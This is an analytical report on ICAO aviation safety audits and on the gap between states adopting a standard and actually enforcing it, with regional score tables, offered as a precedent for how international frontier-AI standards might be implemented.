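# Would international AI safety standards be implemented unevenly across countries? Evidence from aviation safety audits

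## How a country can adopt a safety standard without implementing it

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets safety standards for international flying. Its 193 member states include almost every country in the world, and all of them work from the same standards, including rules on how pilots qualify, how airlines maintain their aircraft and how airports mark their runways. Each state, rather than ICAO, licenses pilots and inspects airlines through a national aviation authority, and some states do this far better than others. ICAO has audited the states' work since 1999.

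Proposals for international rules on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) cite ICAO as a precedent. It is an attractive one because governments that agree on little else have joined it, still regulate their own companies, and let an outside body check how they do it. But membership shows only that a government has accepted the rules. Forecasting how governments would implement AI standards also requires looking at how they have implemented aviation standards, and that record is much less impressive than the membership list.

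Adoption is a state's formal acceptance of a standard, whether by treaty, declaration or national law. Implementation is what the state does to make the standard work in practice, which mostly means hiring and training people, licensing, inspecting and enforcing.

### What states agreed to in 1944

The founding treaty, the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), or Chicago Convention, came into force in April 1947. Under Article 1, every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, so foreign aircraft entering it must obey local rules, and no outside body can legislate for that state.

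With nothing more than that, an airline would have to satisfy a different rulebook in every country on its route. The Convention deals with this through mutual recognition. An aircraft registered in Peru that lands in Madrid carries a Peruvian certificate of airworthiness, and Peru has issued or validated its pilots' licences. Under Article 33 Spain must accept those papers, provided that the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. People in Madrid thus depend on the work of inspectors in Lima. ICAO's *Safety Oversight Manual* (2017) treats this as the reason why oversight is everyone's business: weak oversight in one member state is a threat to international aviation generally. (Safety oversight is the state's work of making sure that companies and individuals follow its safety rules.)

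The minimum standards are in 19 annexes to the Convention. ICAO calls them standards and recommended practices, and now manages more than 12,000 of them across the annexes and a set of related procedures. Fidalgo de Freitas explains in *From participation towards compliance* that a standard contains the word "shall" and covers something ICAO considers necessary for safe or regular air navigation, while a recommended practice contains "should" and covers something ICAO considers desirable.

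Two articles determine how far a standard binds a state. Under Article 37, each state undertakes to collaborate in securing "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in its rules and procedures. This is a promise to work towards common rules, and it leaves room for exceptions, which states can make under Article 38. A state that finds a standard impracticable, or thinks it necessary to keep a different rule, must immediately notify ICAO of the difference between its own practice and the standard, and ICAO must then notify all other members. The state itself judges what is impracticable or necessary.

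Lawyers still disagree about the exact legal status of the standards. But according to Fidalgo de Freitas, they at least agree that any binding force a standard has over a state comes from the state's failure to notify a difference, whether or not that failure is deliberate. A state that says nothing therefore accepts a new standard in full, even if its ministry never read ICAO's letter about it.

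There was a reason to draft the Chicago Convention this way. An earlier treaty, the Paris Convention of 1919, had technical annexes with the same legal force as the treaty itself, and an international commission could amend them by a three-quarters majority. Several important states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, declined to join. In *Regional aviation safety organisations*, Ratajczyk (2014) argues that the looser arrangement of 1944 is a large part of why the Chicago Convention was accepted worldwide. If that is right, easy terms of entry led to both ICAO's large membership and the uneven implementation of its standards.

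### One standard, stage by stage

Air traffic controller fatigue is a convenient example because ICAO has published figures relevant to most of the stages a standard passes through.

The ICAO Council, which has 36 elected member states, approves standards by a two-thirds vote, so 24 governments, about one in eight ICAO members, can pass a rule for everybody. A majority of all ICAO members could still block it, but ICAO records that this has never happened in over 70 years. A proposal usually takes around two years to reach the Council's vote, and states have to apply the result about eight months later. Governments had unusually long notice of the provisions on controller fatigue, which the Council approved in 2016 and which became applicable in 2020.

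The state then has to write the standard into its own law, because an ICAO standard has no direct effect inside a country. ICAO warns that the text of the annexes is not suitable for copying word for word into national regulations. A government can save drafting work by borrowing another state's regulations, but these go out of date as the annexes change. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, 35% of the states that had taken over or adapted outside regulations had no established and comprehensive process for keeping them current. Several years after the provisions on controller fatigue became applicable, only 52% of states had set prescriptive limits, meaning fixed rules on such things as hours of duty and rest.

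A limit on working hours does little unless somebody checks the rosters, so the state needs a regulator with staff. The staff need training, a legal right to enter premises and see records, and pay that competes with industry pay, since they can usually also find work at an airline or an air traffic control company. ICAO found that 45% of states did not ensure that their aviation or accident investigation authorities could recruit and keep enough qualified technical staff.

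Once a regulator has staff, it licenses controllers and then keeps inspecting them and their employers. More than 40% of states had no effective system for continuing surveillance of controllers. ICAO notes that surveillance is harder where the regulator and the air traffic control provider are under the same management. This is plausible, since the inspectors there are checking on colleagues. While 52% of states had set fatigue limits, only 30% could demonstrate a way to monitor compliance with them. So at least 22% of all states, or more than two in five of those with limits, had written the rule but could not demonstrate a way to check whether it was followed.

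Finally, the regulator has to act on what it finds. The *Safety Oversight Manual* calls for a law that lets the regulator restrict operations, suspend or revoke licences and impose fines. In air navigation services, which include air traffic control, ICAO judged that 49% of states lacked effective authority to get safety problems resolved.

A state can stop at any stage of implementing a standard. It can pass no rule, pass one but hire no inspectors, hire inspectors who never visit, or send inspectors whose findings lead to no action. States do not always complete these stages in order. For example, a country may have capable inspectors working from an out-of-date law. ICAO gives a separate percentage for each shortcoming, so its figures do not show how many states fail at several stages at once.

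### Declared differences, undeclared gaps and unenforced laws

From the outside, three quite different situations can all look like "country X does not follow the standard".

A government may lawfully exempt itself from a standard by declaring a difference, but other states don't have to accept the result. Under Article 40, an aircraft or pilot whose certificate records a failure to meet the international standard can fly internationally only with the permission of each state entered. Ratajczyk gives the example of ICAO's age limit for pilots. When the limit was sixty, France applied it strictly and sometimes refused to let British operators into its airspace if one of the pilots was older. ICAO also expects states to report rules that are stricter than its standard or that reach the same goal by another method, so the number of differences a country declares is a poor measure of its safety.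 States can also disagree about how to classify a difference. A former president of ICAO's Air Navigation Commission told Ratajczyk that Spain, France and the United Kingdom had each compared the same European rule with the same ICAO standard. One concluded that the European rule was more demanding, another that it was less demanding, and the third that it was only different in character.

An undeclared gap in law is more serious. The national rules omit or contradict the standard, and the government has told nobody, so other states are entitled to presume full compliance. Ratajczyk gives the example of runway and taxiway markings. If a country departs from the standard markings without declaring it, foreign crews may misread them. Legal writers regard failure to notify as a breach of the treaty. In principle, a state might be responsible for a resulting incident, though Ratajczyk found no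 case that tested this.

A country can also pass a law that matches ICAO's text but that its regulator does not enforce. For example, pilots flying by instruments follow published paths called instrument flight procedures. The criteria for designing these procedures change, and designers are supposed to review each one at least every five years. ICAO reports that states have often published this rule, but that designers miss the deadline because no one inspects them or takes action. Only 33% of states ensure that the reviews take place.

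Article 38 seems unlikely to bring this last situation to light, even though its wording seems to cover it by referring to a state's "practice" as well as its regulations. An official who compares the national regulation with the annex will find that they agree and will report no difference. Discovering the problem requires inspection records, and a regulator that does not inspect has few of those. Few governments would volunteer the problem, either. So even a perfect system of notification would probably capture the first two situations and miss much of the third.

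### How well states report their differences

Fidalgo de Freitas reports that between 1984 and 1994, fewer than half of ICAO's members notified it of any difference from its standards. Some of the rest may have complied with every standard, but others had presumably never checked, and nobody could tell which were which. That uncertainty was one reason the United States began to assess foreign regulators itself and ICAO then set up its own audits.

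The audits also introduced compliance checklists for governments to fill in, as a second way of collecting the same information. According to Ratajczyk, 51% of the checklists due from 165 states audited between 2005 and 2010 came back blank or improperly completed. A European aviation official told Ratajczyk that, at the end of 2013, more than 70% of member states still had no working mechanism for identifying differences and reporting them to ICAO.

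The situation has improved since then. In its report for 2022 to 2024, ICAO found that over 60% of audited states had an effective system for identifying and notifying differences. An online filing tool has probably helped, although only 43% of states used it in that period. The earlier figure and the 60% figure come from different sources, one of them an interview, so the size of the change is uncertain, but there is little doubt that it was an improvement.

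Each state is also supposed to list its significant differences from ICAO standards in its Aeronautical Information Publication, the official handbook for pilots and other operational staff. Ratajczyk cites an ICAO estimate from 2011 that about 76% of states did not do so. Between 2022 and 2024, ICAO found that 80% still had difficulty identifying and publishing these differences. More governments now have a procedure for notifying ICAO, but flight crews seem to be no better informed than they were a decade earlier.

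The causes ICAO lists are mostly mundane. Staff are too few or lack training, the standards are complex and sometimes obscurely worded, and the extent to which a national practice complies is hard to judge. In some states the procedure for notifying differences from the standards is sound, but officials do not carry it out because the steps are unclear or no one is qualified to take them.

Part of the problem is the number of comparisons. Checking more than 12,000 provisions in each of 193 states would take over two million separate judgements, and the work would need redoing whenever an annex changed. Ratajczyk proposed that ICAO "do less but better" by concentrating on differences from the standards that matter most for safety, which would also be more manageable for small administrations. But Article 38 of the Convention requires a state to give notice if its rules differ "in any particular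 respect", and Ratajczyk saw little prospect of governments agreeing to amend it.

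## How ICAO audits a country and what its score measures

Because states report their own gaps poorly, ICAO sends auditors to check. Its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) had covered 187 of the 193 member states by January 2025, according to ICAO. The auditors do not inspect airlines, and ICAO warns travellers not to use the results to judge which airlines are safe.

An ICAO audit produces a list of shortcomings and a percentage called the effective implementation score. Much of what is known about uneven implementation in aviation is based on this score.

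### What the auditors ask about

ICAO divides a state's oversight system into eight critical elements. The table below lists them in plain words. The examples of evidence come from ICAO's *Overview of the USOAP CMA*, and the number of questions on each element from ICAO's *Overview of USOAP CMA* (2023), which describes the 2020 edition of the audit checklist. (CMA stands for "continuous monitoring approach", ICAO's name for collecting information between audits as well as during them.)

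| Critical element | Evidence auditors ask for | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A basic aviation law | Laws, treaties | 30 |
| 2. Detailed regulations | Regulations, procedures for amending them | 109 |
| 3. A regulator with clear duties, enough staff and money | Organisation charts, job descriptions, budget decisions | 72 |
| 4. Qualified technical staff | Training plans and records | 51 |
| 5. Guidance and tools for inspectors and industry | Manuals, procedures, checklists | 130 |
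| 6. Licensing and certification | Completed checklists, licences, certificates | 233 |
| 7. Surveillance of those who hold licences and certificates | Inspection plans and reports | 113 |
| 8. Resolution of safety problems | Letters to companies, fines, suspended licences | 52 |

ICAO calls elements 1 to 5 "establishment" and elements 6 to 8 "implementation". This is a narrow use of "implementation", since hiring and training inspectors, which ICAO counts as establishment, are also part of making a standard work. The checklist has 392 questions on what the state has set up and 398 on how the state uses it.

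Each item on the checklist, called a protocol question, belongs to one element and one of eight audit areas: legislation, the organisation of the regulator, personnel licensing and training, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation services, and aerodromes. ICAO's *How to Conduct PQ Self-Assessment and Submit/Update Corrective Action Plans (CAPs)* (2024), a set of training slides for government officials, includes question 4.223, on whether the regulator makes sure that airlines train their pilots to use collision avoidance systems. To answer it, an auditor checks how the regulator's inspectors apply their procedures, then samples airline training manuals and records.

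Auditors mark a question satisfactory only if the state provides evidence on every part of it. A regulator that does the work but keeps no records therefore gets the same result as one that does nothing.

### One audit, from selection to publication

The audit of the United States in July 2024 is unusually well documented because American officials later described it in a presentation to other governments, *USOAP Audit of the United States*.

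ICAO had last audited the country in 2007. It cannot visit every country often, because it relies on governments to lend it experts and had 114 auditors on its roster at the end of 2024. When planning visits, it considers each country's last score, last visit date, air traffic, accident rate, any unresolved safety warning and progress in correcting earlier findings. It also considers regional balance and its budget. It audits some countries on selected questions only. If a country is too dangerous to visit, or has very little aviation, ICAO may audit it from documents alone.

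Before a full audit, the state fills in a questionnaire about its aviation activity and answers every protocol question itself, attaching evidence. ICAO uses the answers to plan the visit. It does not validate them at this stage, and they do not affect the score, according to ICAO's *Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025).

The United States began preparing for its ICAO audit in January 2023, eighteen months ahead. Officials held monthly meetings across the agencies involved, trained staff in how the audit works, and ran mock audits with their own ICAO-qualified auditors and help from an ICAO regional office. They looked for weak points and tried to fix them before the visit. Some of this must have improved oversight, and some was practice in presenting evidence. A small authority with a dozen inspectors could hardly do the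 same, so the score probably reflects a government's capacity to prepare for an audit as well as its capacity to regulate.

Reuters' *UN Aviation Council initiates audit of US air safety supervision* (2024) reported that twelve auditors from ten countries then spent two weeks in the United States. The American officials counted nine days of actual auditing. For 790 questions, that is about 88 a day, or seven for each auditor. With roughly an hour per question for interviews and reading, the auditors can only sample the evidence.

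The officials complained that auditors did not coordinate what they were looking for, and that nobody on site had the authority to settle disagreements about consistency. If two auditors apply a question differently, two identical regulators can get different scores. People who have just been audited often complain, and ICAO trains its auditors and gives them standard questions to limit inconsistency, but these measures seem unlikely to eliminate it.

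Every unsatisfactory question becomes a finding. The state receives a draft report and has 45 days to comment. The United States' final score was 89.08%, according to *Safety*, a web page of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the main US aviation regulator. Even there, about one in nine applicable questions was unsatisfactory.

The state next writes a corrective action plan for each finding, due 45 days after the final report, and ICAO has 60 days to review it. The plan should name the steps, the office responsible for each and a realistic date. ICAO gives a worked example for question 5.453, on whether the regulator steps in when an airline's records of technical faults point to declining safety. In the example, the regulator's airworthiness office will attend the airlines' reliability meetings, analyse the existing reports, set up a process for special evaluations, and define the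 restrictions it could impose. Under the guidance for this question, the auditor reviews examples of actions taken, so a written procedure alone should not be enough.

A state's corrections do not raise its score until ICAO has checked them. ICAO can often check changes to laws, regulations and procedures from documents, and it marks 265 of the 790 audit questions as suitable for this. Checking corrections to licensing, surveillance and the resolution of safety problems requires a visit or, if that isn't possible, video interviews. ICAO considers making such a visit, called a validation mission, once the state has reported about 75% of its plans in an area as complete and supplied the evidence.

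ICAO then updates the score, which the public can see. Other governments can also read the final report and the individual findings.

### Significant safety concerns

Some problems are too urgent for this timetable. ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Manual* (2011) defines a significant safety concern as a situation in which a state lets somebody use an authorisation or approval without meeting the minimum requirements of the state and of ICAO's standards, creating an immediate safety risk to international aviation. For example, a regulator might let an airline fly abroad on a certificate it issued without checking the airline's maintenance.

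Auditors can identify a concern during an audit or a validation mission. ICAO can also raise one from its office after a mandatory information request, a formal demand for documents or an explanation. If the state does not reply fully and on time, ICAO can treat that as grounds for a finding or, where the facts justify it, a significant safety concern.

In its public warning, ICAO names the state and the part of aviation involved, such as airlines or air navigation services, and adds that the concern "does not necessarily indicate a particular safety deficiency" in the companies. This cautious wording is confusing because the definition requires an immediate risk. The likely explanation is that ICAO has established that nobody is controlling the risk but has not inspected the aircraft.

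No score automatically triggers a warning, so a state with a middling score may have a significant safety concern while a state with a lower score has none.

### How the score works

The formula is simple:

**Effective implementation score = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100**

ICAO leaves out questions that do not apply, such as those on aircraft manufacture in a country that makes no aircraft. If 700 questions apply to a country and 490 of its answers are satisfactory, its score is 490 ÷ 700 × 100 = 70%. If it then corrects 35 findings and ICAO validates the corrections, it has 525 satisfactory answers and its score rises to 75%.

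ICAO can calculate the same percentage for a single element or area, which is often more informative than the overall figure. Suppose all 790 questions in the 2020 edition apply to two states. One has almost no aviation law, regulations or written guidance, but its inspectors are active. The other has excellent laws and manuals, but never inspects anyone after certifying them.

| Subject of the questions | Total | Satisfactory: state lacking laws | Satisfactory: state lacking inspections |
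|---|---|---|---|
| Law and regulations (1, 2) | 139 | 0 | 139 |
| Regulator and staff (3, 4) | 123 | 123 | 123 |
| Guidance and tools (5) | 130 | 32 | 130 |
| Licensing and certification (6) | 233 | 233 | 161 |
| Surveillance (7) | 113 | 113 | 0 |
| Resolution of problems (8) | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| **Total** | **790** | **553** | **553** |
| **Score** | | **70%** | **70%** |

The example is deliberately extreme, and a real inspectorate without legal powers would soon run into problems. But the two governments need quite different help. The state lacking laws needs lawyers and a parliamentary majority, and ICAO could confirm much of its progress from documents. The state lacking inspections needs inspectors, who take years to recruit and train. ICAO now publishes a separate score for elements 6 to 8, which other governments can see. On that score, the state lacking laws would get 100% and the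 state lacking inspections would get 40%.

Even the overall score depends on how ICAO weights the questions. In 2011 ICAO calculated a percentage for each of the eight critical elements and averaged them, so the handful of questions on primary law together counted as much as the hundreds on licensing. Under that method, the state lacking laws would score 66% and the state lacking inspections 71%.

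### What the score leaves out

Under the current formula, every question has the same weight, whatever its importance for safety. A missing training record lowers a state's score as much as a failure to act on a known defect. Only 52 questions cover the resolution of safety problems, so a state whose regulator never enforced anything could lose at most 6.6 percentage points of its overall score on that element. In response, ICAO has marked 212 questions as priorities, because failing them may mean that a state cannot find or fix operational dangers, and it calculates a separate score for them.

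States also get no credit for partial progress. If a question has five parts and the state satisfies four, the answer is still "not satisfactory". A government may work on a finding for years with no effect on its score, then gain the point when it supplies the last document.

ICAO rates the regulator, so its score is closer to a measure of how likely a state is to notice a careless airline than of how safe the state's airlines are. An excellent airline may be based in a low-scoring state, particularly if it flies to countries whose own inspectors check it, and a high-scoring regulator may supervise a careless airline that it has not yet caught.

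Scores are hard to compare over time because ICAO keeps revising the checklist. ICAO cut it from 943 questions in the 2017 edition to 790 in the 2020 edition, which lowered the global score by 1.53% even though no regulator had changed what it did. The 2020 recalculation lowered the 2007 US score from 91.13% to 90.9%. Because both the questions and the audit method had changed since 2007, the US score of 89.08% in 2024 does not show that American oversight had deteriorated.

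The 2024 edition has 851 questions and has applied to most audit subjects since July 2025, according to ICAO's *USOAP* (2026). Results for states that ICAO has not visited since then still come from the older edition, so two scores on the same web page may be based on different questions. The new edition adds a ninth audit area on state safety programmes, which are governments' plans for managing aviation risks. ICAO's *Update on USOAP CMA SSP Protocol Questions* (2026) explains that this area, in use since August 2026, has its own score and does not follow the critical elements.

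A less technical problem is that states know the audit questions in advance. This is fair and lets governments use the questions to improve their own systems, but it also lets them write documents to satisfy the auditor. In air navigation services, ICAO found that states often write technical guidance that mirrors the protocol questions. Inspectors need a checklist that tells them what to verify, by which method, and what result to expect, and ICAO reports that the guidance usually leaves this unclear. Such guidance might help a state with an audit question while being of little use to its inspectors. ICAO describes the practice only for air navigation and does not say how many states it affects, so it is unknown how much this inflates scores, if at all.

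### Whether higher scores go with fewer deaths

A score with these faults could still help identify states where flying is more dangerous. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015) tested this in *International standardization compliance in aviation* by comparing states' compliance with international standards to fatality rates in commercial aviation.

Spence and colleagues used negative binomial regression, a method designed for counts that vary a great deal. Deaths in air crashes vary this way because most countries have none in most years, while a single crash can kill hundreds. The usual form of the model estimates the factor by which expected deaths change with each additional point of compliance, holding the other variables constant. They found that fatalities were related to compliance, and that fatality rates were also associated with a state's GDP and population. In a master's thesis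 of the same title, Spence reported that the fatality rate falls as compliance rises, and that this result was statistically significant regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its commercial operation.

Wealth was the obvious rival explanation, because rich countries can afford newer aircraft and better airports as well as better regulators. Another possible explanation is a competent and honest civil service, which would presumably improve audit results and also make flying safer in ways that audits don't cover. Statistical significance also does not show that an effect is large. The research makes it reasonable to worry more about a state with a low score, but it does not establish that raising the score by ten points would prevent a given number of deaths.

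ICAO presents a more flattering picture in a chart covering 1975 to 2024. The chart compares the actual number of fatal accidents each year, which has fallen, with a projection that multiplies each year's traffic by the lowest accident rate of any year from 1975 to 1999. Actual accidents have stayed well below the projection since the audits began in 1999.

Even with the lowest earlier rate, the projection assumes that flying would have become no safer after 1999 without the audits. If better aircraft, navigation and training would have cut the accident rate by 3% a year anyway, the rate would be less than half its starting level after 25 years. The chart would then show a large gap even if the audits had achieved nothing. Traffic growth would widen the gap further by raising the projection. ICAO itself credits the improvement to the audits together with other factors, including technology.

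The chart also has no comparison group, because ICAO audited almost every country, which leaves no large set of similar unaudited states. A better test would be to track individual states and see whether their accident rates fell after their scores rose, but fatal accidents are so rare in most countries that this would take many years of data. ICAO also considers accident rates when choosing which states to audit, so some will be audited after an unusually bad run, and their rates would probably fall afterwards even without an audit.

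## How large the gap is and where it lies

In 2014 the average state satisfied 62.47% of the applicable questions on ICAO's checklist for how states oversee aviation safety. By the end of 2024 the average had risen to 68.67%, which is real but slow progress. ICAO calculated both averages for the 159 states it had audited or otherwise checked under its current method. The average state still failed almost a third of the questions 80 years after governments signed the Chicago Convention.

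The average for 2025 was 69%, according to ICAO's news release on its 2026 safety report. The world average of 72% in Guyana Chronicle's *Guyana surpasses global standards in ICAO Aviation Security Audit* comes from a separate ICAO programme, which audits aviation security (protection against acts such as hijacking and sabotage) rather than safety.

Most of the results behind each year's average are old. ICAO carried out only 15 audits and six validations in 2025, according to its *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025*. States also have some influence over when ICAO visits. They can request and pay for a visit, as South Africa did for a validation mission scheduled for April 2026 (ICAO 2026). They can also ask for a delay, and ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports seven postponements in 2025. If governments invite ICAO when they have improved and postpone visits when they have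 not, the average will be a little too high.

The 34 states outside the ten-year comparison probably have a similar effect, since they include Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen, which ICAO has never audited. But the 2020 checklist lowered the world average by about 1.5 points, so the underlying improvement may be closer to eight points than six.

### From law to enforcement

The average conceals large differences between the eight critical elements. The table gives the world average for each.

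| Critical element | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| 2. Regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
| 3. Regulator's organisation and funding | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
| 4. Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
| 5. Guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| 6. Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| 7. Surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
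| 8. Resolution of safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

States score highest on having an aviation law and lowest, 21 points below that, on getting safety problems fixed. Between them, scores drop at staffing, recover at licensing and then drop again. Licensing and surveillance need similar technical knowledge, so a shortage of experts cannot easily explain why licensing scores 11 points higher than surveillance. A likelier reason is that airlines must apply to the regulator for a certificate before they can start flying, while surveillance happens only if the regulator plans, funds and carries out inspections itself.

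There are exceptions on the legal side too. In ICAO's *Global Aviation Safety Plan* (2025), the lowest-scoring priority question is about telling pilots of differences from ICAO's standards, and ICAO files that question under law and regulations.

The first five elements rose by an average of 9.6 points over the decade and the last three by only 3.7. Staffing improved most, but so far this has done little for surveillance or resolving problems. Some delay is to be expected because inspectors take years to train.

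Part of the difference could also arise because ICAO can validate new laws and manuals without a visit, so they count toward the score sooner. This effect is probably modest, because only two of the 2025 activities were off-site validations and a full audit covers all eight elements at once.

### Western and Central Africa compared with Europe

ICAO divides its members into seven regions. Its Europe and North Atlantic region has 56 states and includes countries well outside Europe, such as Algeria and Tajikistan. The table shows each region's 2024 average on six of the eight elements, sorted by the last column.

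| Region (member states) | Law | Regulations | Staff | Licensing | Surveillance | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic (56) | 84.5 | 77.2 | 67.3 | 82.8 | 76.8 | 70.5 |
| South America (13) | 78.3 | 81.3 | 65.7 | 77.7 | 62.1 | 63.9 |
| Middle East (15) | 83.7 | 86.2 | 62.5 | 80.3 | 68.0 | 60.9 |
| Asia and Pacific (39) | 69.0 | 70.1 | 57.1 | 75.0 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| North and Central America, Caribbean (22) | 74.5 | 68.5 | 64.4 | 69.1 | 58.1 | 56.6 |
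| Eastern and Southern Africa (24) | 73.5 | 72.2 | 59.8 | 64.4 | 46.4 | 37.6 |
| Western and Central Africa (24) | 82.6 | 77.8 | 61.0 | 58.4 | 48.5 | 35.7 |

Western and Central Africa scores only two points lower than Europe on primary law and slightly higher on regulations. But it scores 28 points lower on surveillance and half as high on resolving safety problems.

In 2014 the African region trailed Europe on every element. The next table shows the gap in points on each element in 2014 and 2024, and how much of it the region had closed.

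| Critical element | Gap in 2014 (points) | Gap in 2024 (points) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary aviation law | 11.0 | 1.9 | 83% |
| 2. Regulations | 14.7 | none | all |
| 3. Regulator's organisation and funding | 26.4 | 7.2 | 73% |
| 4. Qualified technical staff | 22.1 | 6.3 | 71% |
| 5. Guidance and tools | 26.4 | 11.8 | 56% |
| 6. Licensing and certification | 42.8 | 24.3 | 43% |
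| 7. Surveillance | 40.2 | 28.3 | 30% |
| 8. Resolution of safety problems | 40.8 | 34.8 | 15% |

The share of the gap that has closed falls with each step towards enforcement, apart from a small reversal between law and regulations. Countries converge on written rules sooner than on making companies obey them. Anyone who compared only the two regions' laws and regulations in 2024 would have concluded that Western and Central Africa had caught up.

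The gap in enforcement narrowed slowly, even though Europe's score for resolving problems hardly moved in these years, from 69.3% to 70.5%. The African region's score rose from 28.5% to 35.7%. At that pace, it would need nearly fifty years to reach Europe's present level, though this extrapolates from only two data points and is not a forecast. The region improved much more on licensing, where it gained 19 points, and on surveillance, where it gained 14.

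The pattern was somewhat different in Eastern and Southern Africa, where the score for resolving problems rose by almost 14 points, nearly as much as the score for primary law. But the resolution score had started at only 24%, and in 2024 it was still 33 points behind Europe's, while the law score was 11 points behind. The region had closed 28% of the gap in resolution and 45% of the gap in law.

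*ICAO Global Safety Goals and Abuja Targets in Action* (2026), from the African Civil Aviation Commission (AFCAC), gives similar figures for the whole continent in 2025. The African average is 76.7% for primary law, 48% for surveillance and 37.7% for resolving problems.

### The other regions

Across the seven regions, the gap between the best and worst averages is 10 to 18 points for each of the first five elements and 24 to 35 points for each of the last three. It is smallest for staffing, but only because every region does badly there. No region reaches 70%, and staffing is Europe's weakest element. A lack of qualified staff is a problem nearly everywhere, while very weak enforcement is concentrated in Africa.

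The Middle East has the highest score of any region for regulations, at 86.2%, but its score for resolving problems is 25 points lower. That second score rose by seven points over the decade, more than three times the gain in the world average.

Asia and the Pacific fits the general pattern least well. Its score for primary law is the lowest of any region and fell from 69.7% in 2014 to 69.0% in 2024, yet its licensing score is 75%. The region includes both large aviation countries and Pacific islands with hardly any aviation administration, so few of its countries are probably close to its averages.

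Several scores fell in the Americas. In North and Central America and the Caribbean, resolution of safety problems dropped from 64.0% to 56.6%, primary law from 80.1% to 74.5%, and licensing from 73.1% to 69.1%. Surveillance and guidance fell by smaller amounts. In South America, law, licensing, surveillance and resolution of safety problems each fell by one to two points. Staffing scores rose by more than ten points in both regions, so better staffing scores do not guarantee better enforcement.

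Falls of a point or two may mean very little. Asian Aviation's *CAAT* reports that Thailand's overall score fell from 66.08% to 61.60% in January 2022 because ICAO had changed the checklist. The northern region's fall of more than seven points is harder to explain by checklist changes, since the world average for the same element rose under the same changes. One bad audit could not explain it either, because the region has 22 states and a 40-point fall in one of them would lower the average by only about two points.

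### Individual states

The best scores are close to the maximum. Emirates 24/7's *UAE is world's No. 1 in aviation safety compliance* reported a score of 98.86% for the United Arab Emirates in 2015, then the highest ICAO had ever given. Oman's Civil Aviation Authority said Oman's score of 95.95% ranked fifth worldwide in 2025. A year later South Africa scored 94.99%, which ranked seventh according to ATC News' *South Africa's aviation body makes history with latest ICAO audit score* (2026).

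Africa's low averages are therefore a poor guide to any one African country's score. AFCAC lists a final score of 93.78% for Côte d'Ivoire and a preliminary 91.4% for Nigeria, both in the region with the weakest enforcement. These two countries and South Africa score higher than the United States, which has 89.08%. New Zealand is rich and has a long-established regulator, but it scored only 70.05% in 2025, close to the world average and lower than in its previous audit. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (2026) stressed that the auditors had found no significant safety issues.

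ICAO's office for Asia and the Pacific asks every state that scores below 75% to make more effort. FBC News reported that Fiji, with an overall score of 76.25%, ranks 11th of 37 countries in the region. So 26 of the countries (70%) rank below Fiji, and most of them presumably score below 75%.

The gap between countries is clearest in ICAO's list of Asian and Pacific states' scores for one audit area, aerodromes, as of April 2026. Singapore has 100% and Micronesia 0.93%. Of the 39 states and territories listed, 16 score at least 75%, eight are between 60% and 75%, and 12 are below 60%. ICAO has never audited the other three in this area. Nine of the 12 low scorers are below 30%, including Afghanistan, Palau and Vanuatu. The regional average is about 64%, but only eight of the 36 audited states are within ten points of it. Overall scores probably vary less, since few states do equally badly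 in every area.

Twelve of the 36 scores are also very old, from audits between 2007 and 2010, including South Korea's 98.25% and Micronesia's 0.93%. North Korea has 84.25% for aerodromes, well above New Zealand's 72.66%, but ICAO audited North Korea in 2008 and New Zealand in 2025. Some of the old results will be too high by now and others too low. Serkan Simitcioglu, who took charge of ICAO's audit work in 2026, told *USOAP Insight* that there was a clear need to explore time limits for old results, although ICAO had not yet decided anything.

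### Airworthiness and accident investigation

Scores also vary across the eight audit areas. Airworthiness, which covers the certification and maintenance of aircraft, has the highest world average, at 82.5%. Accident investigation has the lowest, at 56.1%, and is the weakest area in every region except the Middle East. Regional differences in airworthiness are fairly small. Even Western and Central Africa scores 77.8%, up from 53.4% in 2014, so a region with weak enforcement overall can still do reasonably well in one technical field.

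ICAO suggests that when each subject was added to the audits may have affected the results. It has audited licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness since 1999, but added accident investigation, air navigation services and aerodromes only in 2005.

| Audit area | Audited since | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness | 1999 | 74.5 | 82.5 | +8.0 |
| Personnel licensing and training | 1999 | 69.6 | 74.5 | +4.9 |
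| Aircraft operations | 1999 | 64.9 | 71.9 | +7.0 |
| Air navigation services | 2005 | 56.9 | 66.4 | +9.5 |
| Aerodromes | 2005 | 60.1 | 66.4 | +6.3 |
| Accident investigation | 2005 | 53.5 | 56.1 | +2.6 |

All three of the later subjects have lower scores than all three of the earlier ones, as ICAO's explanation would predict. But a six-year head start should matter less over time, and the gap has not narrowed. The earlier subjects led by an average of 12.8 points in 2014 and 13.3 points in 2024. The later subjects also developed very differently. Air navigation services improved more than any other technical area, while accident investigation barely changed.

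Late entry may therefore explain some of the original gap, but it does not explain why accident investigation is still so weak. ICAO says many states lack the laws, procedures, people and money for it. A small country may also go years without a serious accident, which makes a permanent team of investigators hard to justify to a finance ministry.

Until recently, ICAO's *Global Aviation Safety Plan* set every state a target for its overall score. The edition for 2026 to 2028, which the ICAO Assembly endorsed in 2025, drops these targets. Critics had told ICAO that high targets with short deadlines were ineffective, and that low-scoring states did not act at all because they knew they could not reach them.

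Under the new targets, states should improve their scores in three areas: qualified staff in accident investigation, qualified staff at aerodromes, and resolving safety problems at aerodromes. This directs scarce money to where the gap is widest. However, the plan also says that every state below the 2025 world average in any of these areas should reach that average by 2028. For a country in Micronesia's position, that may be as discouraging as the old target.

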